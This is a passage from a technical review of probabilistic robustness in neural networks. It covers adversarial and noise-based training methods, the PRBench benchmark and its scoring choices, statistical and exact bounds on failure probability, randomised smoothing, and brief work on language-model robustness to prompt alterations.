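AT-PR (adversarial training for probabilistic robustness, 2025) goes back to searching for adversarial examples. It runs PGD from several starting points and collects the perturbed copies that fool the network. Around each copy, it looks for the largest neighbourhood in which the network is wrong everywhere, then trains on the copy with the largest one. PGD training instead uses whatever high-loss point its search reaches.

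Suppose one search ends in a thin spike where the loss is 5, and another ends in the middle of a broad region of errors where the loss is 2. Random perturbations land in the broad region much more often, so correcting the network there should reduce q more.

In thousands of dimensions the argument is less direct. A cube with half the radius of the CIFAR-10 perturbation set fills only about 10⁻⁹²⁵ of it, so even a wide neighbourhood adds almost nothing to q by itself. Its width can only indicate that the error region extends much farther. If the decision boundary is flat, the width is the distance from the perturbed copy to the boundary, and the copy farthest beyond the boundary normally also has the highest loss. AT-PR and a thorough PGD search would then pick the same example, which may be why the two methods produce such similar networks.

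### Probabilistic Adversarial Training

In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) derive a method called PAT from two probability distributions over pictures. The distance distribution D is Gaussian noise around the original picture. The victim distribution V has density proportional to exp(c · ℓ), so pictures are more likely under V when the network's loss for the correct label is high. An adversarial example has to be likely under both distributions, and training should push D and V apart.

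Their theorem bounds the probability that the network withstands the noise:

1 − q ≥ 1 − ( ln Z − H − KL(D ‖ V) ) / (c · m).

KL(D ‖ V) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much D differs from V. Z is the constant that makes the density of V integrate to 1, H is the entropy of D, and m is the lowest loss on any misclassified picture. By the definition of V, the divergence equals ln Z − H − c · E[ℓ], where the average is over noise from D. Substituting this cancels everything except

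1 − q ≥ 1 − E[ℓ] / m.

This is Markov's inequality for the average loss under noise. For cross-entropy, m is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. The network in the earlier example, which did badly on 1% of the cube, had an average loss of 0.15, so the bound guarantees that it is right on at least 78% of perturbations, while the true figure is 99%. A guarantee at ρ = 0.01 would need an average loss below 0.007.

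Maximising the bound therefore means minimising the average loss under noise, which is the objective of Wang and colleagues. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir prove this themselves. Their ideal estimator draws samples from the product of the two distributions, weights each by exp(−cℓ), and converges to the gradient of this average loss.

The algorithm they actually use instead generates one perturbed copy per picture and weights the copies in a batch by exp(−βℓ), with β = 0.001 in place of c = 0.42. A copy with a loss of 10 gets 99% of the weight of a copy with a loss of 0, so the weights are almost equal. In an appendix, they show that with a large batch this algorithm follows the gradient of the exponentially tilted loss at t = c − β, or about 0.42, averaged over slightly reweighted data. The proof assumes exact samples from the product distribution.

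At the printed settings, PAT's sampler is far from exact. It uses Langevin dynamics, which alternates gradient steps with random noise and reaches the intended distribution only if the amount of noise matches the step size. A step size of 0.3 requires noise with a standard deviation of about 0.77, but the printed value is 0.001. With so little noise, the sampler is practically a gradient attack that starts from a random image and penalizes squared distance instead of enforcing a fixed radius. In practice, PAT is therefore a form of adversarial training, regardless of how it was derived.

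The results fit this description. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir report, in per cent:

| Training method | Clean | PGD attack | Right under noise, 0.1 | Right under noise, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 82.00 | 45.80 | 95.26 | 77.03 |
| CLP | 83.23 | 44.11 | 95.37 | 78.77 |
| AT-PR | 80.33 | 40.58 | 95.25 | 78.22 |
| PAT | 82.44 | 32.53 | 95.53 | 80.62 |

Clean logit pairing (CLP) trains on unperturbed images and penalises any difference between the outputs for an image and its attacked copy. The noise scales are in pixel units from 0 to 1, so 0.1 is about three times the attack radius of 8/255. PAT has the highest accuracy under noise at all four scales tested, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and with two architectures. Its adversarial accuracy is 13 points lower than that of PGD training.

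The noise scores exceed clean accuracy by so much that they must leave out pictures the network misclassifies without noise. Multiplying each noise score by clean accuracy gives the share of all perturbed test pictures that the network classifies correctly. At a noise scale of 0.1, this share is 79.4% for CLP and 78.8% for PAT. At 0.2, it is 65.6% for CLP and 66.5% for PAT. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the training method from that of perturbation size, because the competing methods trained within 8/255 and PAT had no fixed limit. It includes neither PRL nor noise augmentation.

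Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir credit part of the gain to the weights. Without them, a wide network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 under the strongest noise fell from 67.12% to 63.98%. Weights that differ by about 1% are unlikely to explain a three-point drop. Adding the same weights to one-step adversarial training raised a wide network's adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 0.00% to 42.63%, but this looks more like the difference between a run that collapsed and one that did not than an effect of the weights. The results are single figures without error bars.

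### The benchmark

Zhang and colleagues built PRBench because earlier papers used different scores and compared their methods with only a few kinds of adversarial training. It contains 229 models trained on seven datasets: MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CINIC-10, TinyImageNet and a 50-class subset of ImageNet. The ten architectures range from a four-layer network to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

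The benchmark's 13 training methods include ERM, six forms of adversarial training, noise augmentation with three kinds of noise, the tail-mean method of Robey and colleagues, and AT-PR. The benchmark does not list PRASS separately because Zhang and colleagues group it with the tail mean.

The benchmark is independent of Robey and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues, but not of AT-PR, since five of its eight authors also worked on that method. Two of the five, Zhao and Khastgir, later wrote the paper on PAT.

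PRBench defines the probabilistic robustness of an input as the probability that the classifier labels a random perturbation of it correctly, or 1 − q. It estimates this probability from 100 draws and reports the average over test inputs, along with ProbAcc(ρ) at tolerances of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01. Both scores cover only the inputs that the classifier labels correctly without noise, whereas adversarial accuracy is a share of all test inputs.

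The noise is uniform, Gaussian or Laplace, and every perturbation stays inside a cube. The radii are 8/255, 0.08, 0.1 and 0.12 on most datasets, and 0.3 to 0.45 on MNIST. Training uses the smallest radius in each case.

For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with uniform noise at 8/255, the main results are:

| Training method | Clean (%) | ProbAcc(0.01) (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Generalisation error (points) | Seconds per epoch |
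|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 94.85 | 89.82 | 0.00 | 6.24 | 3 |
| Noise augmentation | 94.17 | 94.90 | 0.00 | 4.83 | 3 |
| Tail mean | 89.91 | 92.56 | 0.00 | 3.90 | 61 |
| PGD | 83.83 | 98.01 | 46.34 | 11.40 | 30 |
| TRADES | 83.34 | 98.22 | 48.99 | 10.29 | 25 |
| KL-PGD | 87.55 | 98.14 | 44.77 | 7.28 | 27 |
| AT-PR | 86.35 | 98.24 | 44.01 | 11.69 | 160 |

Zhang and colleagues introduced a variant called KL-PGD. It searches for the perturbation that most changes the network's predicted probabilities, as TRADES does, and then trains on it with ordinary cross-entropy.

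Every form of adversarial training scores about 98% on ProbAcc(0.01), above the tail mean and noise augmentation. The lead grows with the radius. At a radius of 0.12, the average probability of a correct answer is 94.85% for PGD, 70.48% for noise augmentation and 68.27% for the tail mean. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training usually improves robustness to random noise without extra effort, while methods aimed at random noise stay more accurate on clean data and generalise better. They cautiously suggest that practitioners may have little need for separate methods for random noise.

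In this table, AT-PR has 2.5 points more clean accuracy than PGD and almost the same robustness. KL-PGD does slightly better than AT-PR on clean accuracy and AutoAttack, and takes a sixth of the time. But when Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir trained AT-PR again for their own comparison, it was 1.7 points less accurate than PGD on clean images.

The tail-mean network correctly classifies 33.45% of test images under twenty steps of PGD, but none under AutoAttack or the Carlini–Wagner attack. Carlini–Wagner uses the gap between class scores instead of the cross-entropy. Its complete success shows that the network is not robust, and that PGD probably got stuck because the cross-entropy gradient didn't point in a useful direction.

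### Measured training times

Robey and colleagues claimed that their method needs considerably less computation than adversarial training, but in PRBench the tail-mean method takes twice as long as PGD training.

The measured training times agree well with the earlier count of passes through the network. By that count, PGD training takes 33 units per picture and ordinary training takes 3, so PGD should take 11 times as long, and the measured ratio is 10. Training on the tail mean with twenty draws took about 20 times as long as ordinary training, which is roughly the ratio expected with a single threshold update. With ten updates, the expected ratio would be at least 80. The benchmark may have used very few updates, which would leave the threshold badly placed, although parallel computation could also have shortened the time. The listed settings for this method give the number of draws but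 not the number of updates or the training tolerance.

AT-PR used five candidate adversarial examples per picture. Five ten-step searches would take about 150 seconds per epoch on this scale, nearly all of the measured 160 seconds. Probabilistic Adversarial Training needs 100 steps per picture and took about seven minutes per epoch on different hardware.

### Generalisation and the stability bounds

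PRBench defines the generalisation error for random noise as the average robustness on training images minus that on test images, but its reported numbers do not fit this definition. PGD training averages 99.63% robustness on the test images at 8/255, so its reported generalisation error of 11.40 points would put robustness on the training images at 111%. The reported errors make sense only if they include misclassified images, which the robustness scores leave out.

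On that reading, the generalisation error mostly reflects ordinary accuracy. The tail-mean network gets about 92.6% of noisy training pictures right and about 88.7% of noisy test pictures. Noise augmentation gets 93.3% of the test pictures right, which is higher than the tail-mean network's accuracy on its training pictures. The tail mean has the smallest gap between training and test accuracy of the seven methods because it learned the training data less well, so the small gap is not much of an advantage.

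Zhang and colleagues explain the differences with a theory of stability. An algorithm is stable if replacing one training example barely changes the resulting network's loss on any input. A network trained by a stable algorithm cannot depend much on its particular training examples, so its training loss must be close to its expected loss.

How stable gradient training is depends on how smoothly the gradient changes with the weights. The adversarial loss causes trouble because it takes a maximum. If two perturbations have nearly the same loss, a tiny change in the weights can switch the maximum from one to the other, and the gradient jumps. For n training examples and T training steps, the bound on the generalisation error has the form

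1/n + T · (2a² + n · a · b) / (s · (n − 1)).

The constant a limits how fast the loss can change with the weights, s limits how fast its gradient can change apart from jumps, and b limits the size of those jumps. If there are no jumps, b is zero and the bound shrinks roughly as T/n. Otherwise, the bound approaches T · a · b / s rather than zero as the number of examples n grows. b increases with the radius of the perturbation set.

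An average of smooth losses is smooth, so noise augmentation has the better bound under the theory. Zhang and colleagues state that the slope of the tail mean has no jumps either, but this cannot be true in general. In the earlier example with losses θ² and (θ − 2)² on two equally likely perturbations, the tail mean at ρ = 1/2 is the larger of the two losses. Its slope jumps from −2 to 2 at θ = 1, although both losses are smooth. A tail mean over twenty random draws has the same kind of kink, and at ρ = 0.05 or below it is the maximum over the draws.

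Another theorem adds a penalty on the difference between the outputs for a picture and its attacked copy. If the penalty keeps that difference small, the jumps shrink too. Zhang and colleagues use this to explain why adversarial accuracy drops by 25.02 points from training to test pictures for PGD but only 16.12 for TRADES, which has such a penalty. However, the drop is 14.57 points for KL-PGD, which has no such penalty, so the method of searching for perturbations must matter at least as much as the penalty. The theorems also assume a learning rate proportional to 1/t at step t, while the benchmark kept the rate constant for the first 75 of 100 epochs.

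### Why the ranking differs from 2022

Zhang and colleagues found that the code Robey and colleagues released includes test images in ProbAcc(ρ) even when the network misclassifies them without noise. They consider this a likely inconsistency and exclude such images because they don't regard a stable wrong answer as meaningful robustness.

The argument does not support excluding misclassified pictures. ProbAcc(ρ) compares each prediction with the true label, so a picture that the network gets wrong under all noise already counts as a failure, and excluding it removes that failure from the score. Zhang and colleagues justify the exclusion by citing a rule that the robustness of a misclassified input "should be 0", but that rule requires keeping the input and scoring it as zero.

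The effect is largest for inaccurate networks. ALP, a form of adversarial training that penalises output differences, has 73.98% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but scores 97.85% on ProbAcc(0.01), compared with 94.90% for noise augmentation. ALP classifies about 72% of all test pictures correctly both without noise and under at least 99% of perturbations, compared with 89% for noise augmentation.

Apart from the sampling error, multiplying a network's clean accuracy by its benchmark score gives this share exactly. It equals one minus the corrected error of Bungert and colleagues, and it differs from the 2022 score only in giving no credit for pictures that the network gets wrong but whose noisy copies it gets right. For the average score, the product is the share of correct answers over all pictures and perturbations, with misclassified pictures counted as zero. Applied to the CIFAR-10 results,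 it gives, in per cent:

| Training method | ProbAcc(0.01), 8/255 | Average, 8/255 | Average, 0.08 | Average, 0.1 | Average, 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.2 | 92.6 | 72.3 | 58.5 | 44.6 |
| Noise augmentation | 89.4 | 93.3 | 85.6 | 77.5 | 66.4 |
| Tail mean | 83.2 | 88.7 | 78.9 | 70.7 | 61.4 |
| PGD | 82.2 | 83.5 | 82.1 | 81.0 | 79.5 |
| KL-PGD | 85.9 | 87.2 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 82.9 |
| AT-PR | 84.8 | 86.1 | 84.7 | 83.8 | 82.4 |

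At the training radius, noise augmentation now ranks first on both scores and PGD ranks last. Dividing the 2022 quantile accuracies by clean accuracy puts PGD ahead of PRL and PRL ahead of ERM, the same order as in PRBench. The two studies show largely the same behavior from PGD training but differ in how they treat the pictures it gets wrong. Someone who needs correct answers on noisy pictures should count those pictures, because a wrong answer is just as harmful when noise doesn't change it.

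The ranking depends little on whether the score is an average or a threshold, and more on the radius. PGD overtakes uniform noise augmentation between 0.08 and 0.1 and leads by 13 points at 0.12, even with misclassified pictures included. This matches what Wang and colleagues found with a different architecture. At their noise level of 0.5, which corresponds to a radius of about 0.1, noise augmentation at 8/255 reached 76.0% and ERM 57.6%, within two points of the figures here.

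The kind of training noise matters too. Gaussian noise is stronger than uniform noise at the same nominal radius, judging by how much more it lowers the ERM network's accuracy. A ResNet-18 trained with Gaussian noise has 93.32% clean accuracy and classifies 86.0% of all pictures correctly under uniform noise of radius 0.1, more than any network in the table. At radius 0.12, its accuracy falls to 79.6%, level with PGD but behind KL-PGD and AT-PR.

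PGD training compares even less favorably on large pretrained networks. The largest vision transformer in PRBench has 98.04% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 after noise augmentation and 87.85% after PGD training. Counting all images, accuracy under noise of radius 0.12 is 89.1% with noise augmentation, 86.7% with ERM and 85.6% with PGD. For this network, PGD training loses more accuracy than its stability recovers, even at the largest radius tested. Only the PGD-trained network has any resistance to AutoAttack, with 43.05% accuracy.

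Counting all images does not restore the tail-mean method's lead. It scores 83.2% on ProbAcc(0.01), two points below ERM, whereas Robey and colleagues reported it more than nine points above ERM. Bungert and colleagues also measured a score well below the original for the method.

The network trained with noise augmentation is the one in PRBench that most resembles the published PRL network. It has 94.17% clean accuracy, about 89.4% quantile accuracy and 0.28% accuracy against PGD, compared with 93.82%, 88.55% and 0.71% for PRL. This is circumstantial evidence that the PRL network was trained at a tolerance of 1 or more, where PRL becomes a form of noise augmentation.

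## What a probabilistic guarantee says and how it is checked

Quantile accuracy describes a whole test set, but someone who relies on a classifier may need to know about a single input. There are three separate claims here: the training objective is low, the measured ProbAcc(ρ) is high, and q, the probability that a random perturbation fools the classifier, has a certified limit for one input. Training alone establishes only the first, and only for the training pictures, using an estimate from a few random draws. In Bungert and colleagues' experiments, training at ρ = 0.01 did not even give the best ProbAcc(0.01).

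A measured score does not settle the third claim either. The published PRL network has a ProbAcc(0.01) of 88.55% on CIFAR-10, so a new picture from the same source has about an 88.5% chance of passing, but the score can't be used to tell which pictures will pass. Outside a test set, nobody knows a new picture's correct label, so testing noisy copies of it can show that the network nearly always gives the same answer, but not that the answer is right.

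A picture may also arrive already perturbed. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) explain in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* that a worst-case certificate still works in this case if the perturbation set is symmetric, because the clean picture then lies within the same radius of the received one. A guarantee for 99% of perturbations does not necessarily cover the clean picture, which may belong to the other 1%.

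The theorem of Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir limits q for one input by its average loss under noise. Training alone does not give a guarantee this way, because nobody can compute that average exactly for a deep network. It has to be estimated from samples, and counting the wrong labels among those samples normally gives a tighter limit on q.

### How many draws a claim needs

If an input fails with probability q on each draw, the chance of no failures in n independent draws is (1 − q)ⁿ. When no failures are observed, the 95% upper bound on q is the value at which this chance equals 5%. For 100 draws the bound is 2.95%, so seeing no failures in 100 draws does not show that q is below 1%. An input with q = 1% would have no failures in 100 draws 37% of the time. Showing that q is below 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 draws with no failures, or 473 with one. As a rule of thumb, the upper bound after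 n draws with no failures is about 3/n.

Robey and colleagues pass a picture at ρ = 0.01 if the network fails on at most one of 100 draws, but one failure in 100 is compatible with a true failure rate q of up to 4.7%. A picture with q = 2% passes this test 40% of the time, and one with q = 0.5% fails it 9% of the time. These errors partly cancel over a whole test set, and few pictures were near the threshold for the PRL network, so the total is much more reliable than the result for any borderline picture.

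Certifying many inputs separately takes more draws per input. If 10,000 pictures all had a q of exactly 1%, about 495 would get through 299 draws without a failure by chance. Being 95% confident that every certificate in the set is correct takes 1,215 draws without a failure for each picture.

Estimating an average over a dataset takes far less computation and often needs only one draw per picture. Wang and colleagues point out that a few fragile inputs account for most of the failures in such an average. The failures of a single very robust input, however, are too rare for ordinary sampling to measure.

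### Estimating very small failure rates

If q is 10⁻⁸, plain sampling needs about 10¹⁰ draws to estimate it with a standard error of 10%. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) instead uses multilevel splitting, which divides one rare event into a series of fairly common ones. The technique dates from a 1951 study of particle transmission.

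The method needs a measure of how close each perturbed input is to failing. For a classifier, this is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right class, and the input fails when the difference reaches zero. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It draws N perturbations from r and computes the difference for each.
2. It keeps the tenth of them that are closest to failing, and sets the new level at the smallest difference among these.
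3. It copies the survivors at random until there are N points again.
4. It moves each copy by a random walk that rejects any step back below the level.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the level reaches zero.

Each round multiplies the estimate by one tenth, so eight full rounds correspond to a q of 10⁻⁸. With 10,000 points and 1,000 random-walk steps per point in each round, the eight rounds take about 80 million evaluations of the network, less than 1% of what plain sampling would need.

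Webb and colleagues tested this on a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had shown that the network violates 172 of its 500 safety properties, each for at least one input. Plain sampling with 10¹⁰ draws found violations of all but eight of these. Splitting found violations of all 172, typically in about 3 seconds per property, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling. Neither method reported a violation of the other 328. On an image network with about two million weights, a splitting estimate for one picture took 5 to 15 minutes.

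If the true q is zero, the level never reaches zero and the algorithm would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop it once the running estimate falls below a floor, which in one experiment was about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. Any failure the algorithm finds is a real counterexample, but finding none does not prove that none exist. The result is an estimate of q, not an upper bound on it. The random walk may not explore the region above each level thoroughly, and Webb and colleagues saw bias when they kept more than a tenth of the points in each round.

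They also followed an MNIST network through training with a method that certifies robustness at a radius of 0.1. On 50 test images, the median failure probability fell for random perturbations of radius 0.2, but at radius 0.3 robustness began to decline after about 20 passes through the data. So a low failure rate at one radius is poor evidence of a low failure rate at a larger one.

Zhang and colleagues note that later estimators are more efficient because they use the network's internals, whereas splitting needs only its outputs.

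### Bounds that hold with certainty

Some applications need limits on q that do not depend on which samples are drawn. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) computes such limits by dividing the perturbation set into boxes. Interval arithmetic starts from the range of each input in a box and computes a range for each sum and activation in turn, which gives a range for the network's output. If the output range lies entirely on the safe side, every input in the box is safe, and if it lies entirely on the unsafe side, every input fails. Otherwise the algorithm splits the box and repeats the calculation on each part.

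Suppose that after some splitting, boxes with a total probability of 97% provably pass, boxes totaling 1% provably fail, and boxes totaling 2% remain undecided. Then q is certainly between 1% and 3%, and further splitting narrows the range. In the January 2025 version of their paper, Boetius and colleagues use sharper bounds than plain intervals and process many boxes in parallel. On a robustness problem for ACAS Xu, a system that steers unmanned aircraft away from collisions, their program took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier program.

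This approach does not extend to photographs, because halving each of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 cube just once produces 2³⁰⁷² boxes. The difficulty is partly inherent in the problem. The survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) recounts that deciding whether a network with the common ReLU activation has any failure in a region is NP-complete. Boetius and colleagues note that computing the probability of failure is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of an NP-complete problem. Small control networks can therefore have bounds on q that hold with certainty, while image classifiers mostly have to rely on statistical bounds.

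### Randomised smoothing

With two classes, the quantile 0-1 loss at ρ = 1/2 equals the error of a majority vote over random perturbations, except when the vote is tied. Randomised smoothing uses this vote as the classifier. With more classes, the loss and the vote's error can differ. If the correct label gets 40% of the votes and three others get 20% each, the correct label wins, but the quantile loss is 1 because q = 0.6 is greater than 1/2.

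The vote changes slowly as the input moves, because the noise around a picture and the noise around a slightly shifted copy cover almost the same region. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value, a label with a share p of the votes keeps at least a share

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ )

after any shift of Euclidean length s, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If p = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, the label keeps its majority for every shift shorter than 1.16. The bound holds for any network and any direction, including one that an attacker has computed from the network's weights. The attacker must only choose the shift before the program draws the noise.

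Neither the quantile objective nor ProbAcc offers this protection, because the network still answers at a single point, which an attacker can choose. A vote at that point uses the network's answers on fresh noisy copies of it, most of which fall where the network is right. The same count of noisy copies can therefore support a worst-case guarantee if the system answers by voting.

The corresponding guarantee also depends on the type of noise, and it is very weak for the uniform noise in a cube used in the PRL experiments. If the radius is 8 levels and all 3,072 pixel values shift by one level, the old and new cubes share only about 10⁻⁸⁶ of their volume. A label that wins 99% of the votes is then guaranteed to be safe only against changes whose sizes add up to less than 7.84 levels over the whole picture.

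Smoothing requires extra computation and reduces accuracy. In the ImageNet experiment of Zargarbashi and colleagues, with σ = 0.5, each picture took 2,000 passes through the network: 50 to choose the label and 1,950 to certify it. The certificate covered shifts of length up to 0.14, for which a label needs about 61% of the votes. Smoothing certified 70.06% of the pictures, and 56.08% were both certified and correctly classified. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, spreading a shift of this length evenly over an ImageNet picture changes each value by less than a tenth of one of the 255 levels, while the usual ImageNet attack can change each value by up to four levels.

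A larger σ would extend the radius, but the network would have to classify noisier pictures. A deterministic verification method in the same comparison needed one pass per picture and reached 35.0% certified accuracy, though it used a different architecture.

Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce the computation by weakening the guarantee. Their method approves a picture if a score that takes little compute, such as the network's highest class probability, exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold on held-out pictures so that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs have their label changed by an attack and are still approved. This takes 51 passes instead of 2,000 and approves 56.11% of the pictures. Using the full certificate for the rest raises the share to 72.35% at an average of 829 passes. The attacker may still choose the worst perturbation, but the guarantee now holds only on average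 over inputs, not for each one.

### Repeated tries and directed search

A limit on q bounds the chance that a single perturbation drawn from r causes a failure, but repeated tries raise that chance. If q is 1%, the probability of at least one failure in n independent tries is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% after 100 tries and 95% after 300. If q is 10⁻⁶, it takes a million tries to reach 63%. A service that limits the number of queries could therefore protect against an attacker who only adds random noise, if q is small enough.

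A gradient search makes such limits nearly irrelevant. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10 pictures that it classifies correctly without noise. It classified 99.30% of perturbed copies correctly under uniform noise of radius 8/255, but only 6.33% of the pictures after ten steps of PGD at the same radius. The 2022 PRL network had an adversarial accuracy below 1%. An attacker also needs to succeed only once per picture, because a deterministic network will fail every time the same perturbed picture is resubmitted.

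Webb and colleagues concede that a failure probability may be the wrong measure against an effective adversary, because the distance to the nearest counterexample matters more in that case. Even if its q is very small, a system that faces attackers therefore needs evidence about the worst case, such as accuracy under strong attacks or a smoothing certificate.

### Natural noise and the choice of r

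Many perturbations, such as the noise a camera sensor adds to every frame, are not chosen by an attacker to cause mistakes. Wang and colleagues give the example of a network that diagnoses disease from scans made on imperfect equipment. One network might resist every perturbation of 80% of the scans but often fail under random noise on the other 20%. They would prefer a network that is right on 95% of random perturbations overall, even if an attacker could defeat it more often. If noise makes the first network wrong half the time on that 20%, it errs on 10% of noisy scans, twice as many as the second. The example shows why a hospital might care more about q than about the worst case, but it is hypothetical, and in PRBench adversarially trained networks were usually very stable under random noise too.

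Webb and colleagues argue that a self-driving car's network almost certainly cannot be perfectly robust, and that the manufacturer still has to decide whether it is safe enough to use. Knowing the probability of failure is more useful for that decision than knowing only that some failure exists.

How small q has to be depends on how often the system encounters new noise. If the noise in successive frames were independent, a network processing 30 camera frames a second with q = 1% would fail about once every three seconds. A system that combines several frames could tolerate these isolated failures, but not a dirty lens that caused the same error in every frame. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) treats the step from a network's failure probability to a safety claim about the whole system as a separate problem.

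The main objection is that the true r is rarely known. Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier work assumes a fixed distribution, usually uniform or Gaussian, and leaves the user to justify one for the application, which is often infeasible. Real noise may also depend on the picture. For example, sensor noise can be stronger in dark areas, and motion blur depends on how fast the object moves. Fog and rain change many neighbouring pixels together, which independent pixel noise almost never does.

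Their remedy is to consider a whole family of distributions over the perturbation set and report the lowest probability of a correct answer that any of them gives. This value can't exceed the probability under any single r in the family, and it can't fall below the worst-case result. If the family includes distributions that put all their weight on one perturbation, it equals the worst-case result. To search the family, they train a small network to produce a mixture of Gaussian distributions that makes the classifier fail as often as possible. In one version the noise is independent of the picture, and in the others it depends on the label, the picture or both. For the same ResNet-18, the shares of correct answers were, in per cent:

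| Perturbations | Radius 8/255 | Radius 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 99.30 | 97.26 |
| Learned noise, independent of the picture | 91.10 | 73.25 |
| Learned noise, depending on the label | 86.51 | 64.88 |
| Learned noise, depending on the picture | 95.01 | 84.17 |
| Learned noise, depending on both | 90.98 | 76.27 |
| PGD, ten steps | 6.33 | 0.05 |

Changing r at radius 8/255 raises the failure rate from 0.7% to as much as 13.5%. Even noise that does not depend on the image raises it to 8.9%. A ProbAcc or a value of q therefore means little unless the distribution r is also stated.

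The table shows that the search misses the worst distributions, although Wang, Zhang and colleagues call their estimates conservative. Noise that may depend on the picture includes independent noise as a special case, so its true minimum cannot be higher. Yet the search found 95.01% for picture-dependent noise and 91.10% for independent noise. Like accuracy under PGD, these figures are upper bounds on the true minimums. The user also still has to choose the family of distributions, and a distribution trained to cause failures may not resemble anything a real sensor produces.

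Wang and colleagues reply in part that training does not require an exact r, because the training noise only has to cover the perturbations that matter. Their experiments varied the strength of the noise but did not search for structured noise of the kind in the table. Testing still requires an accurate r, so the guarantee is most convincing where engineers can record the noise itself, for instance by photographing the same scene many times with the same camera.

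### Uses beyond image classifiers

Researchers have tested failure probabilities on other kinds of network, such as the collision predictor and the aircraft controller, though not with the quantile training objective. Boetius and colleagues also verify fairness, where the randomness comes from the population instead of noise. For example, a network that approves credit might have to approve disadvantaged applicants at least 0.8 times as often as advantaged ones, and bounds on the two approval probabilities can prove or disprove that it does.

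*Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) proposes a limit on a network's mean squared error that holds with high probability at a given level of input noise. The method treats the network as a black box, and Levene and Harris tried it on several real-world data sets.

Language models face random changes too, such as typing errors or a different layout of the same question. In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B, which have 7 to 8 billion weights. They chose nine classification tasks on which the models did well with the original prompts but worse with altered ones, and used 200 examples per task and 200 random alterations of each example. They found that alterations often shift a model's scores in a consistent direction.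 Subtracting an estimate of this shift can restore some of the lost accuracy without retraining the whole model, though it does not help on some tasks.

Their certificate limits how far a score can move. If the average shift is at most C and the variance at most V for each of m prompts, then with probability at least 1 − φ no score moves by more than

C + √( V · m / φ ).

This follows from Chebyshev's inequality, which requires no particular distribution of the alterations. The bound is loose, though. For 100 prompts and φ = 0.05, the second term is about 45 standard deviations. A second version of the bound grows much more slowly with the number of prompts, but it requires independent, bounded perturbations and a limit on how steeply the model's scores can change. Zhou and colleagues prefer certificates of this kind to randomised smoothing because smoothing must run the model many times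 for every prompt, and its vote over altered prompts can't be accurate if the model handles them badly.
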